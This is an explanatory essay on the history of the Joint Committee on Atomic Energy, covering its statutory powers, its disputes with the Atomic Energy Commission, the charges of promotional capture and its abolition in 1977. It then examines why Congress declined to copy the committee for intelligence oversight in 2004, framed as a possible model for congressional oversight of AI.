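# The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for congressional oversight of AI

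## How Congress created the committee and what powers it had, 1945 to 1954

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), made up of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw American atomic weapons and nuclear power from 1946 to 1977. Congress set it up in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which also created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the atomic program. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), no other permanent joint committee of modern times has had the power to send bills to the floor. In December 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin cited what Congress did with nuclear energy in the 1940s as the precedent for a joint committee on AI.

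### The ordinary path of a bill

Most legislative work in Congress happens in committees that belong to one chamber. A bill introduced in the House goes to the standing committee (a permanent committee with a fixed subject area) that covers its topic. That committee can hold hearings, rewrite the bill and report it (send it to the full House for a vote). It can also do nothing, and most bills fail this way. In the Senate, a committee with its own members and staff does the same work. If the two chambers pass different texts, they either trade amendments until the texts match or appoint a conference committee, in which a majority of each chamber's delegation must accept the compromise.

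Federal spending normally requires two laws. An authorization permits a program, and an appropriation, written by a separate pair of committees, provides the money.

Joint committees usually study a subject and advise Congress but cannot submit bills. In 1946, the same year it created the JCAE, Congress created the Joint Economic Committee to supply facts and analysis on economic trends. Before the JCAE, a few temporary joint committees had been allowed to submit bills, including one on the organization of the executive branch in 1920, but no permanent one had.

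### From Vandenberg's resolution to the 1946 Act

On September 6, 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, two senators made proposals on atomic energy. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a rudimentary bill for a board of executive officials that drew little attention. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee of the House and Senate to study the development, control and use of atomic energy and report its recommendations. The Senate adopted Vandenberg's resolution three weeks later without debate. The resolution did not advance in the House, where allies of President Truman preferred to keep the subject with the existing standing committees, which Democrats controlled.

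The administration's own plan was a bill that the War Department had drafted. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on October 3. It would have created a powerful commission to control all sources of atomic energy and conduct research for military, industrial, scientific and medical purposes, while keeping atomic energy close to the military. In the House, the May-Johnson bill went straight to the Military Affairs Committee, where the War Department had allies. In the Senate, members fought over which committee should get it, because several thought that referring it to Military Affairs would signal that atomic energy was only a weapon.

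McMahon got around the deadlock by proposing, with Vandenberg's support, a special committee of the Senate alone. The Senate agreed on October 22. The committee could report bills, which was unusual for a temporary panel. Vandenberg opposed an attempt to double its size from nine members to 18, arguing that a large committee would scatter responsibility and that the military would more readily trust a small one with secrets. The Senate settled on 11. The Congressional Research Service says these arguments influenced the size of the later joint committee, which is a little odd, since the JCAE had 18 members, though only nine of them were senators.

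By the time the House Military Affairs Committee reported the May-Johnson bill in November, White House support for it had weakened. The bill severely limited the president's power to remove the commissioners and their administrator, and Truman privately withdrew support. McMahon's special committee began hearings on November 27, and on December 20 McMahon introduced a new bill, S. 1717. It placed atomic energy under a civilian commission whose members the president could remove, with a joint congressional committee to oversee it. The special committee unanimously approved an amended version. The Senate passed it on June 1, 1946, and the House followed on July 20 by more than three to one, after defeating a motion to send the bill back to Military Affairs. The conference committee changed so little of the Senate's text that one of its House members complained of never having been given a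 chance. Truman signed the bill on August 1.

Almost nobody in either chamber debated the joint committee. Senators mainly discussed patents and the commercial uses of nuclear technology. Representatives worried that the AEC would shut out private enterprise, and some doubted that it could keep secrets. McMahon gave most of the rationale for the committee in a written explanation he placed in the *Congressional Record*, arguing that Congress needed the means to watch the AEC, assess its operations and change its powers as circumstances changed.

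Congress gave the AEC ownership of all the country's fissionable material and nearly every plant able to produce it. Representative Clare Booth Luce described members as torn between distaste for the AEC's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security without the agency. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this unease explains why so many members accepted an unusually strong oversight committee. That is plausible, but it is an inference from a debate in which members hardly mentioned the committee.

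The legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 book is the standard study of the committee, found no sign that Congress had considered how the committee would handle nominations, which chamber would supply its chair, or how it would report bills. They guessed that this loose design came from a wartime arrangement. The four chairmen of the House and Senate Appropriations and Military Affairs committees had acted as an informal joint committee, passing hidden budgets for the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the atomic bomb, without exposing it.

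### What section 15 gave the committee

The committee's powers fill one section of the 1946 Act, number 15, which runs to five short paragraphs.

The committee's power rested on exclusive jurisdiction. All "bills, resolutions, and other matters" in either chamber relating primarily to the AEC, or to the development, use or control of atomic energy, had to go to the joint committee. A rival committee therefore could not amend an atomic bill, delay it or write a competing one. The word "primarily" meant that other committees could still handle bills that touched on atomic energy only in passing. Otherwise, only the appropriations committees kept a say in atomic energy matters.

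The committee's power to legislate came from a provision that its senators report to the Senate, and its representatives to the House, "by bill or otherwise". This power distinguished the JCAE from an advisory panel like the Joint Economic Committee.

Congress also told the committee to make "continuing studies" of the AEC and of the problems of atomic energy. Committees could already investigate agencies within their jurisdiction, but Congress made this a standing duty for the joint committee and gave it the power to hold hearings, take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas.

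The AEC's duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities was more unusual. An ordinary committee has to ask for information, so it has to know roughly what to ask about, which is hard when a program is secret. The AEC had to volunteer what it was doing, and "currently" meant that it had to do so promptly. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) reported that in practice it received a classified progress report twice a year and many separate reports on individual projects, and that the two staffs were in daily contact. The committee also saw restricted data (the legal category for secrets about weapons and nuclear materials) that other committees of Congress could not get.

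This duty bound the AEC because it was in a statute. Congress creates many of its committees by resolution, and a resolution governs Congress's own members but does not bind an executive agency. Herbert Jasper, who examined the JCAE for the Congressional Research Service in 1975, thought the AEC might have ignored the same words in a resolution.

The committee could hire whatever experts, consultants, technicians and clerks it thought necessary. The 1946 text capped their salaries at civil service rates for comparable work, but the 1954 version has no such cap. In the summer of 1946, Congress limited every standing committee except Appropriations to four professional and six clerical employees. The JCAE averaged about 20 employees, roughly double that limit.

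Besides its own staff, the committee could use the "services, information, facilities, and personnel" of government departments, including the agency it was supposed to oversee. This was very useful to a new committee in a highly technical field, but it also blurred the line between the committee and the agency. Green and Rosenthal called the result a "legislative-administrative hybrid". Critics later accused the committee of promoting the industry it was meant to watch.

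In its early years the JCAE could study, question and propose, but it had no regular bill through which to set terms for the AEC. In 1946 Congress had authorized whatever sums the agency might need, with no expiry date, so the AEC did not have to return to the committee each year for a new authorization. By its own account, the committee did relatively little legislating before 1954.

### The 1951 waiting period and the 1954 Act

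The committee's next gain came in October 1951, when Congress relaxed secrecy to let the AEC share some restricted data with other countries. The data could cover such matters as reactor development and the production of fissionable material, but not weapon design. The commissioners had to agree unanimously that the arrangement would promote American security. The president had to reach the same conclusion in writing, after a written recommendation from the National Security Council. Then the joint committee had to be "fully informed" for 30 days before the AEC could complete the arrangement. Only days when Congress was in session counted, and recesses of more than three days in either chamber were excluded.

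The Congressional Research Service counts this as the start of the JCAE's legislative veto. That term usually means a procedure by which Congress, or part of it, can cancel an executive action without passing a law. The 1951 text did not provide for a vote of disapproval, but it gave the committee a month to summon the commissioners, object in private or start work on a bill to forbid the arrangement. Green and Rosenthal still thought the provision was obviously meant to give the committee a chance to block the action.

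Congress later imposed the same kind of delay on many other decisions, including long-term electricity contracts, civilian agreements with foreign governments and the prices the AEC guaranteed for plutonium. These delays lasted 30 or 45 days. In 1958 Congress gave itself a full veto over agreements on military cooperation. The two chambers had 60 days to block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. The Supreme Court held vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983. For several of the shorter delays, the committee could waive the remaining days by written resolution, and it often did. An agency that wanted to act quickly therefore had a reason to settle the committee's objections early, and the JCAE frequently got its way without formal action.

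In August 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 law with a new Atomic Energy Act, which required more of the government to share information with the committee. The Defense Department now had to keep the committee fully and currently informed about everything it did with atomic energy. Every other government agency had to supply atomic information only when the committee requested it. The act also required the committee to hold hearings on the state of the atomic industry in the first 60 days of each session.

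The same law let the committee classify information that it originated, using the executive branch's standards. The Congressional Research Service considers this another source of the committee's power, because the JCAE could keep such material from other committees. The committee kept its files in vaults behind an armed guard, and from 1953 it could authorize its members and staff to carry firearms on duty.

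### Eighteen members, ten votes

No more than five of the nine members from each chamber could belong to one party, so with two parties each delegation split five to four. A party that led both delegations held ten of the 18 seats. If united, it could carry any question without votes from the other party, but one defection would produce a nine-to-nine tie. The committee would also have been evenly divided if different parties had controlled the House and the Senate and each had taken five seats in its own chamber's delegation, but one party held both chambers in every Congress during the JCAE's existence.

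The committee voted as one body, so any ten of its 18 members could approve a measure. Nine senators and one representative could outvote the other eight representatives, and the reverse was also possible. In a conference committee with nine members from each chamber, a compromise needs at least five votes from each delegation. The 1946 text did not specify a voting threshold for the JCAE. In 1954 Congress required a majority of the committee's members to approve anything it reported, but did not require a separate majority from each chamber.

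The chair was a potential source of friction between the House and Senate. At first the committee's members elected the chair, and senators held the post until 1953, except for several months after McMahon died in July 1952, when Representative Carl Durham filled in. Sterling Cole of New York then became the first chair elected from the House. The 1954 law made the post alternate between the chambers with each new Congress. Committee members from the chamber whose turn it was chose the chair.

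Although no rule required it, party leaders also tended to appoint senior members, include people from the armed services and foreign relations committees, and keep some balance among regions. A seat did not count against the Senate's limits on committee assignments, and nobody had to give up another committee to take it. There was no limit on how long members could serve on the committee, and turnover was low, so they had years to learn a subject that few of their colleagues could follow.

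### How an authorization bill moved

The committee's regular legislative work dates from the 1954 Act, which for the first time required the AEC to get authorization for new construction and land purchases. Congress broadened the requirement in 1957 and extended it to the agency's whole budget in 1963. The procedure for authorization bills developed by custom.

The chair and the ranking member introduced the administration's proposal at the same time as a pair of bills, marked "by request" to show that the administration had written the text. Both bills went to the JCAE, which received all legislation on atomic energy. The full committee held the hearings, some public and some closed. Witnesses testified to a single committee, whereas an ordinary bill would have gone through separate hearings in each chamber.

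The committee then wrote a "clean bill", a new text that included its changes, and reported it to both chambers with identical written reports, on the same day or within a few days. A senior committee member from each chamber filed the report there. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, said in 1960 that members made every effort to write a report all of them could accept, and published separate views only when they disagreed on something fundamental.

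The House and Senate therefore considered the same bill on the floor, with the same arguments for it, from the only committee with full access to the facts. Members seldom amended it. The second chamber usually adopted the version the first had passed, or the two exchanged a few amendments.

If differences remained, the leaders appointed a conference, and its members came from the JCAE. Conferees on other bills also came largely from the committees that had handled them, but those were separate House and Senate committees, each defending its own text. The JCAE's conferees had already written the bill together. From 1958 to 1977, only four annual AEC authorization bills needed a conference, those for fiscal years 1958, 1959, 1962 and 1963. The shared committee was one reason. Another, according to the Congressional Research Service, was that the AEC and the JCAE had usually worked out their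 differences before there was a bill.

Even with an authorization, the AEC had to get its money through the appropriations committees, where the JCAE's influence was uneven. From 1951, up to three JCAE senators sat with the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered the atomic budget. The House Appropriations Committee, which reportedly regarded the JCAE as an "irresponsible newcomer", turned down repeated requests for the same arrangement.

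## How the committee gained influence, was accused of capture and was abolished, 1947 to 1977

The JCAE made little use of its powers at first. Green and Rosenthal, whose study covers the committee's first 15 years, called it relatively passive from 1947 to 1949. Late in 1949 the committee began pressing the AEC to expand its programs. From 1955 to 1958 it fought the executive branch openly, and by 1960 the executive hardly contested its leadership.

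### The first years and the hydrogen bomb

Early on, the committee mostly protected the AEC from the rest of Congress, especially the House Appropriations Committee. In one budget fight, it had to keep the Senate in session until dawn, a day before Congress was due to adjourn, to win a compromise the AEC could accept.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. McMahon, who had returned as chair that year, urged Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The AEC's scientific advisers and three of its five commissioners opposed a crash program. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

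H. L. Nieburg reported in a 1962 study of the AEC and Congress that the committee had received credit for the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. That overstates its role, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Lewis Strauss, then an AEC commissioner, also wanted the bomb. But the committee was now telling the agency to do more, after earlier mainly defending its work. Green and Rosenthal described the AEC of these years as "willing but cautious", though most of the commissioners were unwilling to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

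### Anderson against Strauss

Strauss became chair of the AEC in 1953 and also advised President Eisenhower personally on atomic energy. The law required him, as head of the AEC, to keep the committee fully and currently informed, but he withheld some information, claiming a right to advise the president in confidence.

Senator Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat who chaired the committee in 1955 and 1956, led the opposition. He and Strauss already disliked each other. Strauss had opposed a plan for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to sell electricity to AEC plants, and had declined to defend the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer against charges of disloyalty. The Senate historian Richard Baker, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, thought the underlying cause of the quarrel was Anderson's determination that Congress should take part in the work of executive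 agencies.

They also disagreed about who should build nuclear power plants. Strauss wanted private companies to build them with federal help. Democrats on the committee wanted the government to build reactors too, and backed a bill directing the AEC to build six prototypes. House Republicans narrowly defeated the bill in late July 1956.

By then the two sides were fighting over a safety report. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) reconstruct the dispute from the agency's and the committee's files in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation. A group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison planned a reactor, later named after Enrico Fermi, on Lake Erie about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that produces at least as much fissionable material as it uses. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with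 air or water. In November 1955, part of the core of a much smaller experimental breeder in Idaho had melted during a test.

The AEC's outside panel of reactor experts reviewed the plans and reported on June 6, 1956, that there was too little information to give assurance that the plant could run at that site "without public hazard". The panel wanted a larger research program, and its most cautious members wanted a full-scale prototype built at a remote site first.

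The AEC did not send this report to the JCAE. On June 28 Strauss told a House Appropriations subcommittee about plans to attend the plant's groundbreaking in August, although the agency had not yet decided whether to permit construction. The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the panel's conclusions to the same subcommittee to argue for more research money. Murray then told Anderson about them. So the JCAE, which had the strongest legal right to information of any committee in Congress, learned of a serious safety warning from a dissenting commissioner after a rival committee had heard it.

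Anderson demanded the full report. AEC officials replied that their advisers could not be independent if Congress saw their advice while a decision was pending. They also worried that outsiders would misread a document that was one step in a longer negotiation over safety. These concerns were reasonable, but acting on them would have kept the committee out until the decision was made. On July 13 the AEC sent the report with a request to treat it as "administratively confidential". The committee sent it back the same day, and Anderson gave the governor of Michigan the substance of the report.

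On August 4 the AEC issued a conditional construction permit, over Murray's objection. The agency's staff believed the company could solve the safety problems before it needed an operating license. Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings. He and Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the committee, called for separating the AEC's regulatory work from its promotional work. The same day they met a labor official to discuss how to challenge the permit, and the committee's staff director offered the unions informal technical help. Three unions petitioned against the permit at the end of the month. In 1957 the committee secured a law requiring more formal and open licensing procedures.

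The company went ahead with the plant, and some of its fuel melted in an accident in October 1966.

Strauss declined a second term in 1958, and Eisenhower nominated John McCone to succeed him. The committee's senators, who handled AEC nominations, agreed to the appointment only after McCone assured them, in public and closed hearings, that he shared the committee's view of how to run the agency. According to Nieburg, McCone kept to this and worked with the committee on AEC programs even when that meant opposing the president's budget policy.

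### Influence before the decision

The committee's control over the AEC increased as the 1954 authorization requirement expanded to cover the agency's whole budget by 1963. From 1957 the committee used the authorization bills to start projects that the executive branch opposed, and it refused to accept the administration's budget ceilings as a reason to omit them. When the committee was largely united, Congress almost always followed it.

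Even so, Green and Rosenthal concluded that the committee exerted most of its influence without legislating. It insisted on information while matters were pending, so its members could argue about a program before the AEC had committed itself. Legislation usually comes after an agency has chosen a course and has a position to defend. The bills still mattered, because officials knew the committee would write the next one. Nieburg thought the arrangement also depended on the executive branch being unable or unwilling to push back.

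Because the committee and the AEC settled many important questions in private negotiation, other members of Congress had no competing proposals to choose from. Even Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. An overseer also has less reason to look hard for faults in a decision it helped to make.

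### Was the committee captured?

Capture usually means that an industry has made its regulator serve the industry's interests. The broader term "promotional capture" describes an overseer that has adopted the goal of advancing the technology or industry it oversees, whether or not the industry caused this.

By that definition, the case against the committee is strong. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's essence was a "positive sense of mission", and they considered this a bigger departure from tradition than its joint structure. Its members wanted the country to develop nuclear power and had specific projects they wanted built. Green and Rosenthal believed that under ordinary committees the country would have invested substantially less in atomic energy and its atomic technology would have been considerably less advanced.

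The AEC had a similar problem, because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. As commercial reactors came on line in the 1960s and 1970s, safety groups called this an inherent conflict of interest. A more detached committee might have corrected for it, but the JCAE was badly placed to do so because it wanted the promotion to succeed.

Some of the most telling testimony came from one of the committee's own members, Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat. He joined in 1971, after the military had refused to tell a Foreign Relations subcommittee he chaired where American atomic weapons were stationed overseas. Despite 18 years on the Armed Services Committee, he had not known how many such weapons there were. He found the information on the JCAE, but was shocked by the committee's closeness to the AEC and the Pentagon. He was especially disturbed by the "most unbelievable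 influence" of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and wanted nuclear ships and submarines costing billions of dollars.

The committee had long been allied with Rickover. Nieburg also reported that it had received credit for saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from hostile Navy leaders. But Rickover was a government officer, so Symington's complaint is better evidence that the committee had adopted a military program than that private companies controlled the committee.

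In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, made the charge about industry directly. Its 38-page study, *Stacking the Deck*, portrayed the committee as a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The phrase stuck, but Symington's account deserves more weight because the study came from a campaigning group at a time when the committee was already losing influence in Congress.

The Fermi dispute is evidence on the other side. The committee's leaders publicized a safety warning that the AEC wanted to keep private, and they helped opponents of the plant. Their motives were mixed. It was an election year, Anderson was feuding with Strauss, and both Anderson and Holifield wanted the government to build reactors itself. Mazuzan and Walker include the committee among the bodies eager to promote peaceful atomic energy, but also describe it as the only one able to oversee the AEC in the traditional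 way. The committee did useful oversight here, in large part because of a quarrel over how to promote nuclear power. After relations improved in 1958, it had less incentive to look for problems.

The committee also held hearings on the dangers of radiation. In 1957 and 1959 it took public testimony on fallout from weapons tests, and Muhlenberg College's *Biological and environmental effects of nuclear war* (2011) lists another set of hearings from 1959 on the effects of nuclear war on people and the environment. The committee's published hearings also covered nuclear waste and the health effects of nuclear energy, according to Stanford University's library guide, *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. These hearings are evidence against the idea that the committee simply hid the risks, but they are weaker evidence against promotional capture, because people who want a dangerous technology to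 spread have their own reasons to make it safe. Mazuzan and Walker found this view among the reactor experts of the 1950s, who thought that civilian nuclear power depended on protecting the public.

The order of events suggests that the committee was committed to promoting atomic energy before an industry could have captured it. It was pushing for expansion by late 1949, when the government monopoly established in 1946 left hardly any private nuclear industry. In the mid-1950s its leading Democrats were fighting the private utilities' approach to nuclear power, which would be strange if the utilities controlled the committee.

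*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the outline for a book on how American policy changes, treats nuclear power as a "policy monopoly", in which a few like-minded people control a subject. In general, Baumgartner and Jones argue, economic interests build these monopolies with the help of sympathetic officials, often while the public is enthusiastic about a new technology. In the nuclear case, the sympathetic officials were there before the economic interests. By the 1970s there was a commercial industry that wanted much of what the committee had always wanted, so it would have been hard for outsiders to tell whether the committee was following its own convictions or had been captured by the industry.

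### Losing control of the subject

In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the agency's staff without the approval of the committee, which had always insisted on the final say over such changes. Some committee members were angry, but others admired Ray's leadership, and the reorganization went through. Herbert Jasper concluded from this in 1975 that the committee nearly always won when it was united, but that an AEC chair with enough support among the other commissioners could prevail over a divided committee.

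In the early 1970s the committee was dividing over nuclear power, as some members began to worry about safety and public health. Some also wanted to turn it into a joint committee on energy in general, and others resisted.

The energy shortages of 1973 and 1974 brought the committee more critics. In *Congress and National Energy Policy* (1984), quoted at length by the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, James Everett Katz describes an odd coalition. Opponents of nuclear power wanted a separate safety agency, supporters of coal, oil and solar power wanted a fairer share of federal research, and energy planners wanted one agency to set priorities among all energy sources. Atomic Insights argues that fossil fuel interests did at least as much as the antinuclear left to slow nuclear power. Katz's account supports the claim that fossil fuel interests took part, but it doesn't establish which group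 mattered most.

In the fall of 1974 President Ford signed a law abolishing the AEC, the agency the committee had been built to oversee. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research on nuclear and other energy. This was close to what Anderson and Holifield had demanded 18 years earlier. Katz thought Congress had to "disarm" the committee first, since it had a history of obstructing reorganizations that might slow atomic development.

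Meanwhile, other members of Congress were demanding access to nuclear information. In July 1974 Symington introduced a bill to give the Senate what it needed for its decisions. Representative Melvin Price, the committee's chair, introduced a House version that required the committee to report to both chambers. According to a budget office memo in the Ford Library, the committee voted unanimously for its own version two weeks later, and the AEC had no objection.

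In the House, a panel on committee reform led by Representative Richard Bolling proposed taking civilian nuclear power away from the JCAE. In October 1974 the House instead gave its Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs a continuing duty to review nonmilitary nuclear energy, including nuclear waste. Bills still went to the JCAE, but a second committee now had official standing to hold hearings and build expertise on the same programs.

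Committees often lose control of a subject this way. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed a series of issues through committee hearings and found that new committees often claim a subject as people come to see it differently. People first saw nuclear power as a matter of weapons and scientific progress. Once they also saw it as a question of pollution and public health, committees that dealt with those problems had a claim to it. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, add that strict rules decide which committee considers a bill, but committees are much freer to hold hearings when no bill is before them. The JCAE's exclusive right to atomic bills therefore only partly protected it from other committees.

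### Abolition

In January 1977, the Democratic majority in the House took away the committee's power over legislation in that chamber. This was the decisive step, because the committee had already lost the powers that mattered when it was formally abolished in August. The *New York Times* reported the move on January 5 as a sign that liberals were determined to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to the environment, public health and the spread of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service places this comment beside the August abolition, but it refers to the January decision.

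According to the legislative history printed with U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977), the Senate passed the abolition bill on March 31. The House amended and passed it on August 5, and the Senate accepted the amendments the same day. The committee legally ceased to exist on September 20, when the president signed the bill.

Congress divided the committee's work among the House and Senate committees that already covered each part of it under their own chambers' rules. Those committees received its files, with duplicates where a record concerned more than one of them. Agencies still had to keep Congress "fully and currently informed." The secretary of energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now owed this duty to the committees that oversaw them, and the Defense and State departments owed it to those responsible for the national security side of nuclear energy. Committees could still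 borrow staff from the agencies, but they had to pay for them and first get written consent from their chamber's administrative committee.

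## Why Congress did not copy the committee for intelligence oversight in 2004

Congress set up the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001. In July 2004, 27 years after the JCAE's abolition, the Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed two ways to fix it. Congress adopted neither the first, a joint intelligence committee modeled on the JCAE, nor the second, a committee in each chamber that could both authorize intelligence programs and appropriate the money for them.

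Proposals for a joint intelligence committee went back to 1948. A resolution before the House in the 103rd Congress (1993 to 1994) would have given such a committee exclusive jurisdiction over intelligence legislation and rotated its chair between the House and Senate each year.

### The Commission's case

The 9/11 Commission thought the existing House and Senate intelligence committees lacked the power, influence and "sustained capability" for their job. Few members of Congress knew much about intelligence, and secrecy made it hard for the rest to learn. The Commission therefore wanted a small group with enough time to master the subject and clear responsibility for the results. The Senate committee then had 17 members and the House committee 20. The Commission suggested seven or nine members from each chamber, with no term limits, a nonpartisan staff and at most one more seat for the majority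 party than for the minority.

A joint committee with nine members from each chamber would have had the same makeup as the JCAE. The Commission also wanted the committee to conduct "continuing studies" of the agencies, a phrase from the 1946 Act. But it wanted Congress to create the new structure by resolution, whereas Congress had created the JCAE by statute. Unless the Commission meant a joint resolution, which has the force of law once the president signs it, the resolution itself could not have required the agencies to keep the new committee informed.

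The Commission said little about why it had chosen the JCAE. In Roll Call's August 2004 article *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, the Commission's spokesman, Al Felzenberg, said that the old committee had "a lot of prestige" and a lot of power. The Congressional Research Service wrote that supporters could point to greater secrecy, better coordination, quicker and more certain action, and less duplicated work.

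The JCAE held a single set of hearings and rarely needed a conference, which supports the claims about speed and duplication. On coordination, the Commission argued that putting one director in charge of national intelligence would achieve little if divided committees gave the agencies conflicting directions. The benefit of secrecy is more doubtful, because a smaller group is less likely to leak but also less likely to notice an abuse.

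### What Congress adopted

In late August the Senate's party leaders, Bill Frist and Tom Daschle, appointed 22 senators to work out how the Senate should respond. Two weeks later Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill, S. 2774, to carry out the Commission's recommendations. Its Section 302 would have forbidden Congress to adjourn until each chamber had changed its rules to adopt one of the two options for intelligence oversight.

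In October, Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, told the Senate that there was "virtually no support" for the joint committee (Congressional Record, 2004). McCain complained that the working group's plan, Senate Resolution 445, adopted neither option. He tried to add only the second, which would give the Senate Intelligence Committee control of intelligence appropriations. He described a multibillion-dollar program that the Intelligence Committee had decided to cancel after many hearings, but that the Appropriations Committee funded anyway. Agencies could see that the Appropriations Committee was the one to go to when they wanted a project approved.

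The Senate rejected McCain's amendment 74 to 23, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consolidating Intelligence Appropriation and Authorization in a Single Committee*. It adopted the resolution two days later, on October 9. According to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 445* (2004), the Senate ended term limits on the Intelligence Committee, cut its membership to 15 and gave it an oversight subcommittee. The Senate also created an intelligence subcommittee within the Appropriations Committee, which kept control of intelligence funding.

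By the following February, even that subcommittee was "all but dead", according to Roll Call's *Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas* (2005). The House had adopted only one of the Commission's oversight recommendations, which was to create an oversight subcommittee. It had also widened the majority's advantage on its intelligence committee from two seats to three, although the Commission had recommended a maximum of one. In 2010 a commission on weapons of mass destruction concluded that congressional oversight was still dysfunctional.

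Congress was much more willing to reorganize the executive branch than itself. The Senate had passed its bill to restructure the intelligence agencies by 96 votes to 2 the day before it rejected McCain's amendment. The Commission had expected this difficulty and warned that committee assignments matter to members almost as much as the maps of their districts. Representative Pete Hoekstra, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said "That ain't gonna happen" about giving his committee the power to appropriate money, because every other committee would want the same power.

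Congressional leaders had a different objection. Roll Call reported that they did not believe that combining both chambers had made the JCAE strong. Their objection had merit, because much of the committee's strength came from exclusive jurisdiction, access to information and members who usually agreed. Separate House and Senate committees could have the first two. The joint structure helped most after the members had agreed on a bill, because it avoided a dispute between the House and the Senate.

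### One committee or several

Inouye also argued that concentrating oversight of a secret subject was dangerous. In other fields, reporters, lobbyists and outside groups tell Congress what agencies are doing. Hardly anyone can do this for intelligence, so Inouye wanted several committees to check one another. He also warned that the agencies might "co-opt" a very powerful chair. Inouye was attacking McCain's amendment, but his argument applies even more strongly to a joint committee, which would have replaced two intelligence committees with one. It also resembles Symington's complaint about the JCAE.

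Inouye had a stake in the outcome, as the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that controlled most intelligence spending. Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat who had chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had less at stake. Graham had once liked the idea of permanently merging the House and Senate intelligence committees, which had investigated the 2001 attacks together. By October 2004 he had changed his mind and wanted more people in Congress watching the agencies. He said that four committees had some oversight of the push for war in Iraq, but only the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the tough questions.

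Graham had served for ten years on the committee he was praising, and three failures out of four are a weak argument for having several committees. But with only one committee, the outcome would have depended entirely on whether that committee asked.

### Could Congress have rebuilt it?

The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether a new committee with the JCAE's legal powers would have the same influence. Its best-supported reason is that the JCAE gained its power over time through personalities and circumstances. The committee was passive in its early years, even though it already had exclusive jurisdiction and its right to information. Some of its later power came from new laws that created waiting periods and authorization bills. Congress could give a new committee both from the start, but it could not guarantee a chair as determined as McMahon or Anderson.

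Another reason was the loss of the legislative veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let either chamber overrule the attorney general's decision to allow a deportable immigrant to stay. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights in this way only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. The Congressional Research Service thought the ruling would presumably deny a modern committee one of the JCAE's most powerful tools.

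That probably overstates the loss. Most of the JCAE's so-called vetoes only required an agency to report and wait, and the Court distinguished such rules from the veto it struck down. A waiting period could still give a new committee a month to question officials and start work on a bill. The committee might not be able to waive the remaining days, as the JCAE often did, because a committee acting alone would then be changing what an agency could lawfully do. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could get similar control through instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. But the appropriations committees write those reports, and the JCAE never controlled appropriations.

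Presidents might also resist disclosure more than they did in the JCAE's time. Strauss had resisted it too, however, and the committee's senators used the next nomination to get a promise of cooperation. Senators can still do that, although a president determined to protect information could still resist.

Split party control of Congress is a more serious problem. The JCAE never faced it, and the Congressional Research Service called the likely effect "simply unknown". But when each party controls one chamber, a committee built like the JCAE would be evenly divided between them. Republicans held the Senate and Democrats the House from 1981 to 1987, and control has been split several times since.

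A tied committee might not make much difference to legislation, since a bill needs both chambers anyway, but it would hinder investigations more. Ordinarily, a party that controls only one chamber can use that chamber's committees to investigate a president of the other party. On an evenly divided joint committee that approved subpoenas by majority vote, that party would need at least one vote from the president's party to issue one.

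The last doubt was whether the rest of Congress would defer to a joint committee. Most members in the JCAE's time knew little about atomic energy and had little interest in it, so they deferred to the committee. The Congressional Research Service thought that in 2004 nearly all members had a strong interest in intelligence and counterterrorism, and that many had specialized knowledge. The 9/11 Commission thought few had broad knowledge of intelligence. Even if the Commission was right, members who care about a subject are unlikely to give up their say just because they lack expertise. Leaders of the Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees, many of which would have had to surrender jurisdiction to a joint committee with a mandate that broad. The JCAE lost control of nuclear power after more members began to worry about safety and waste.

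### The same duty to inform

Congress created the Senate intelligence committee in 1976 and the House one in 1977, and gave both the same right the JCAE had to be kept "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service cites the chambers' own rules for this right, but Congress also wrote it into law in 1980, with some qualifications. The committees had therefore had a statutory right to information for 24 years when the 9/11 Commission found oversight dysfunctional in 2004.

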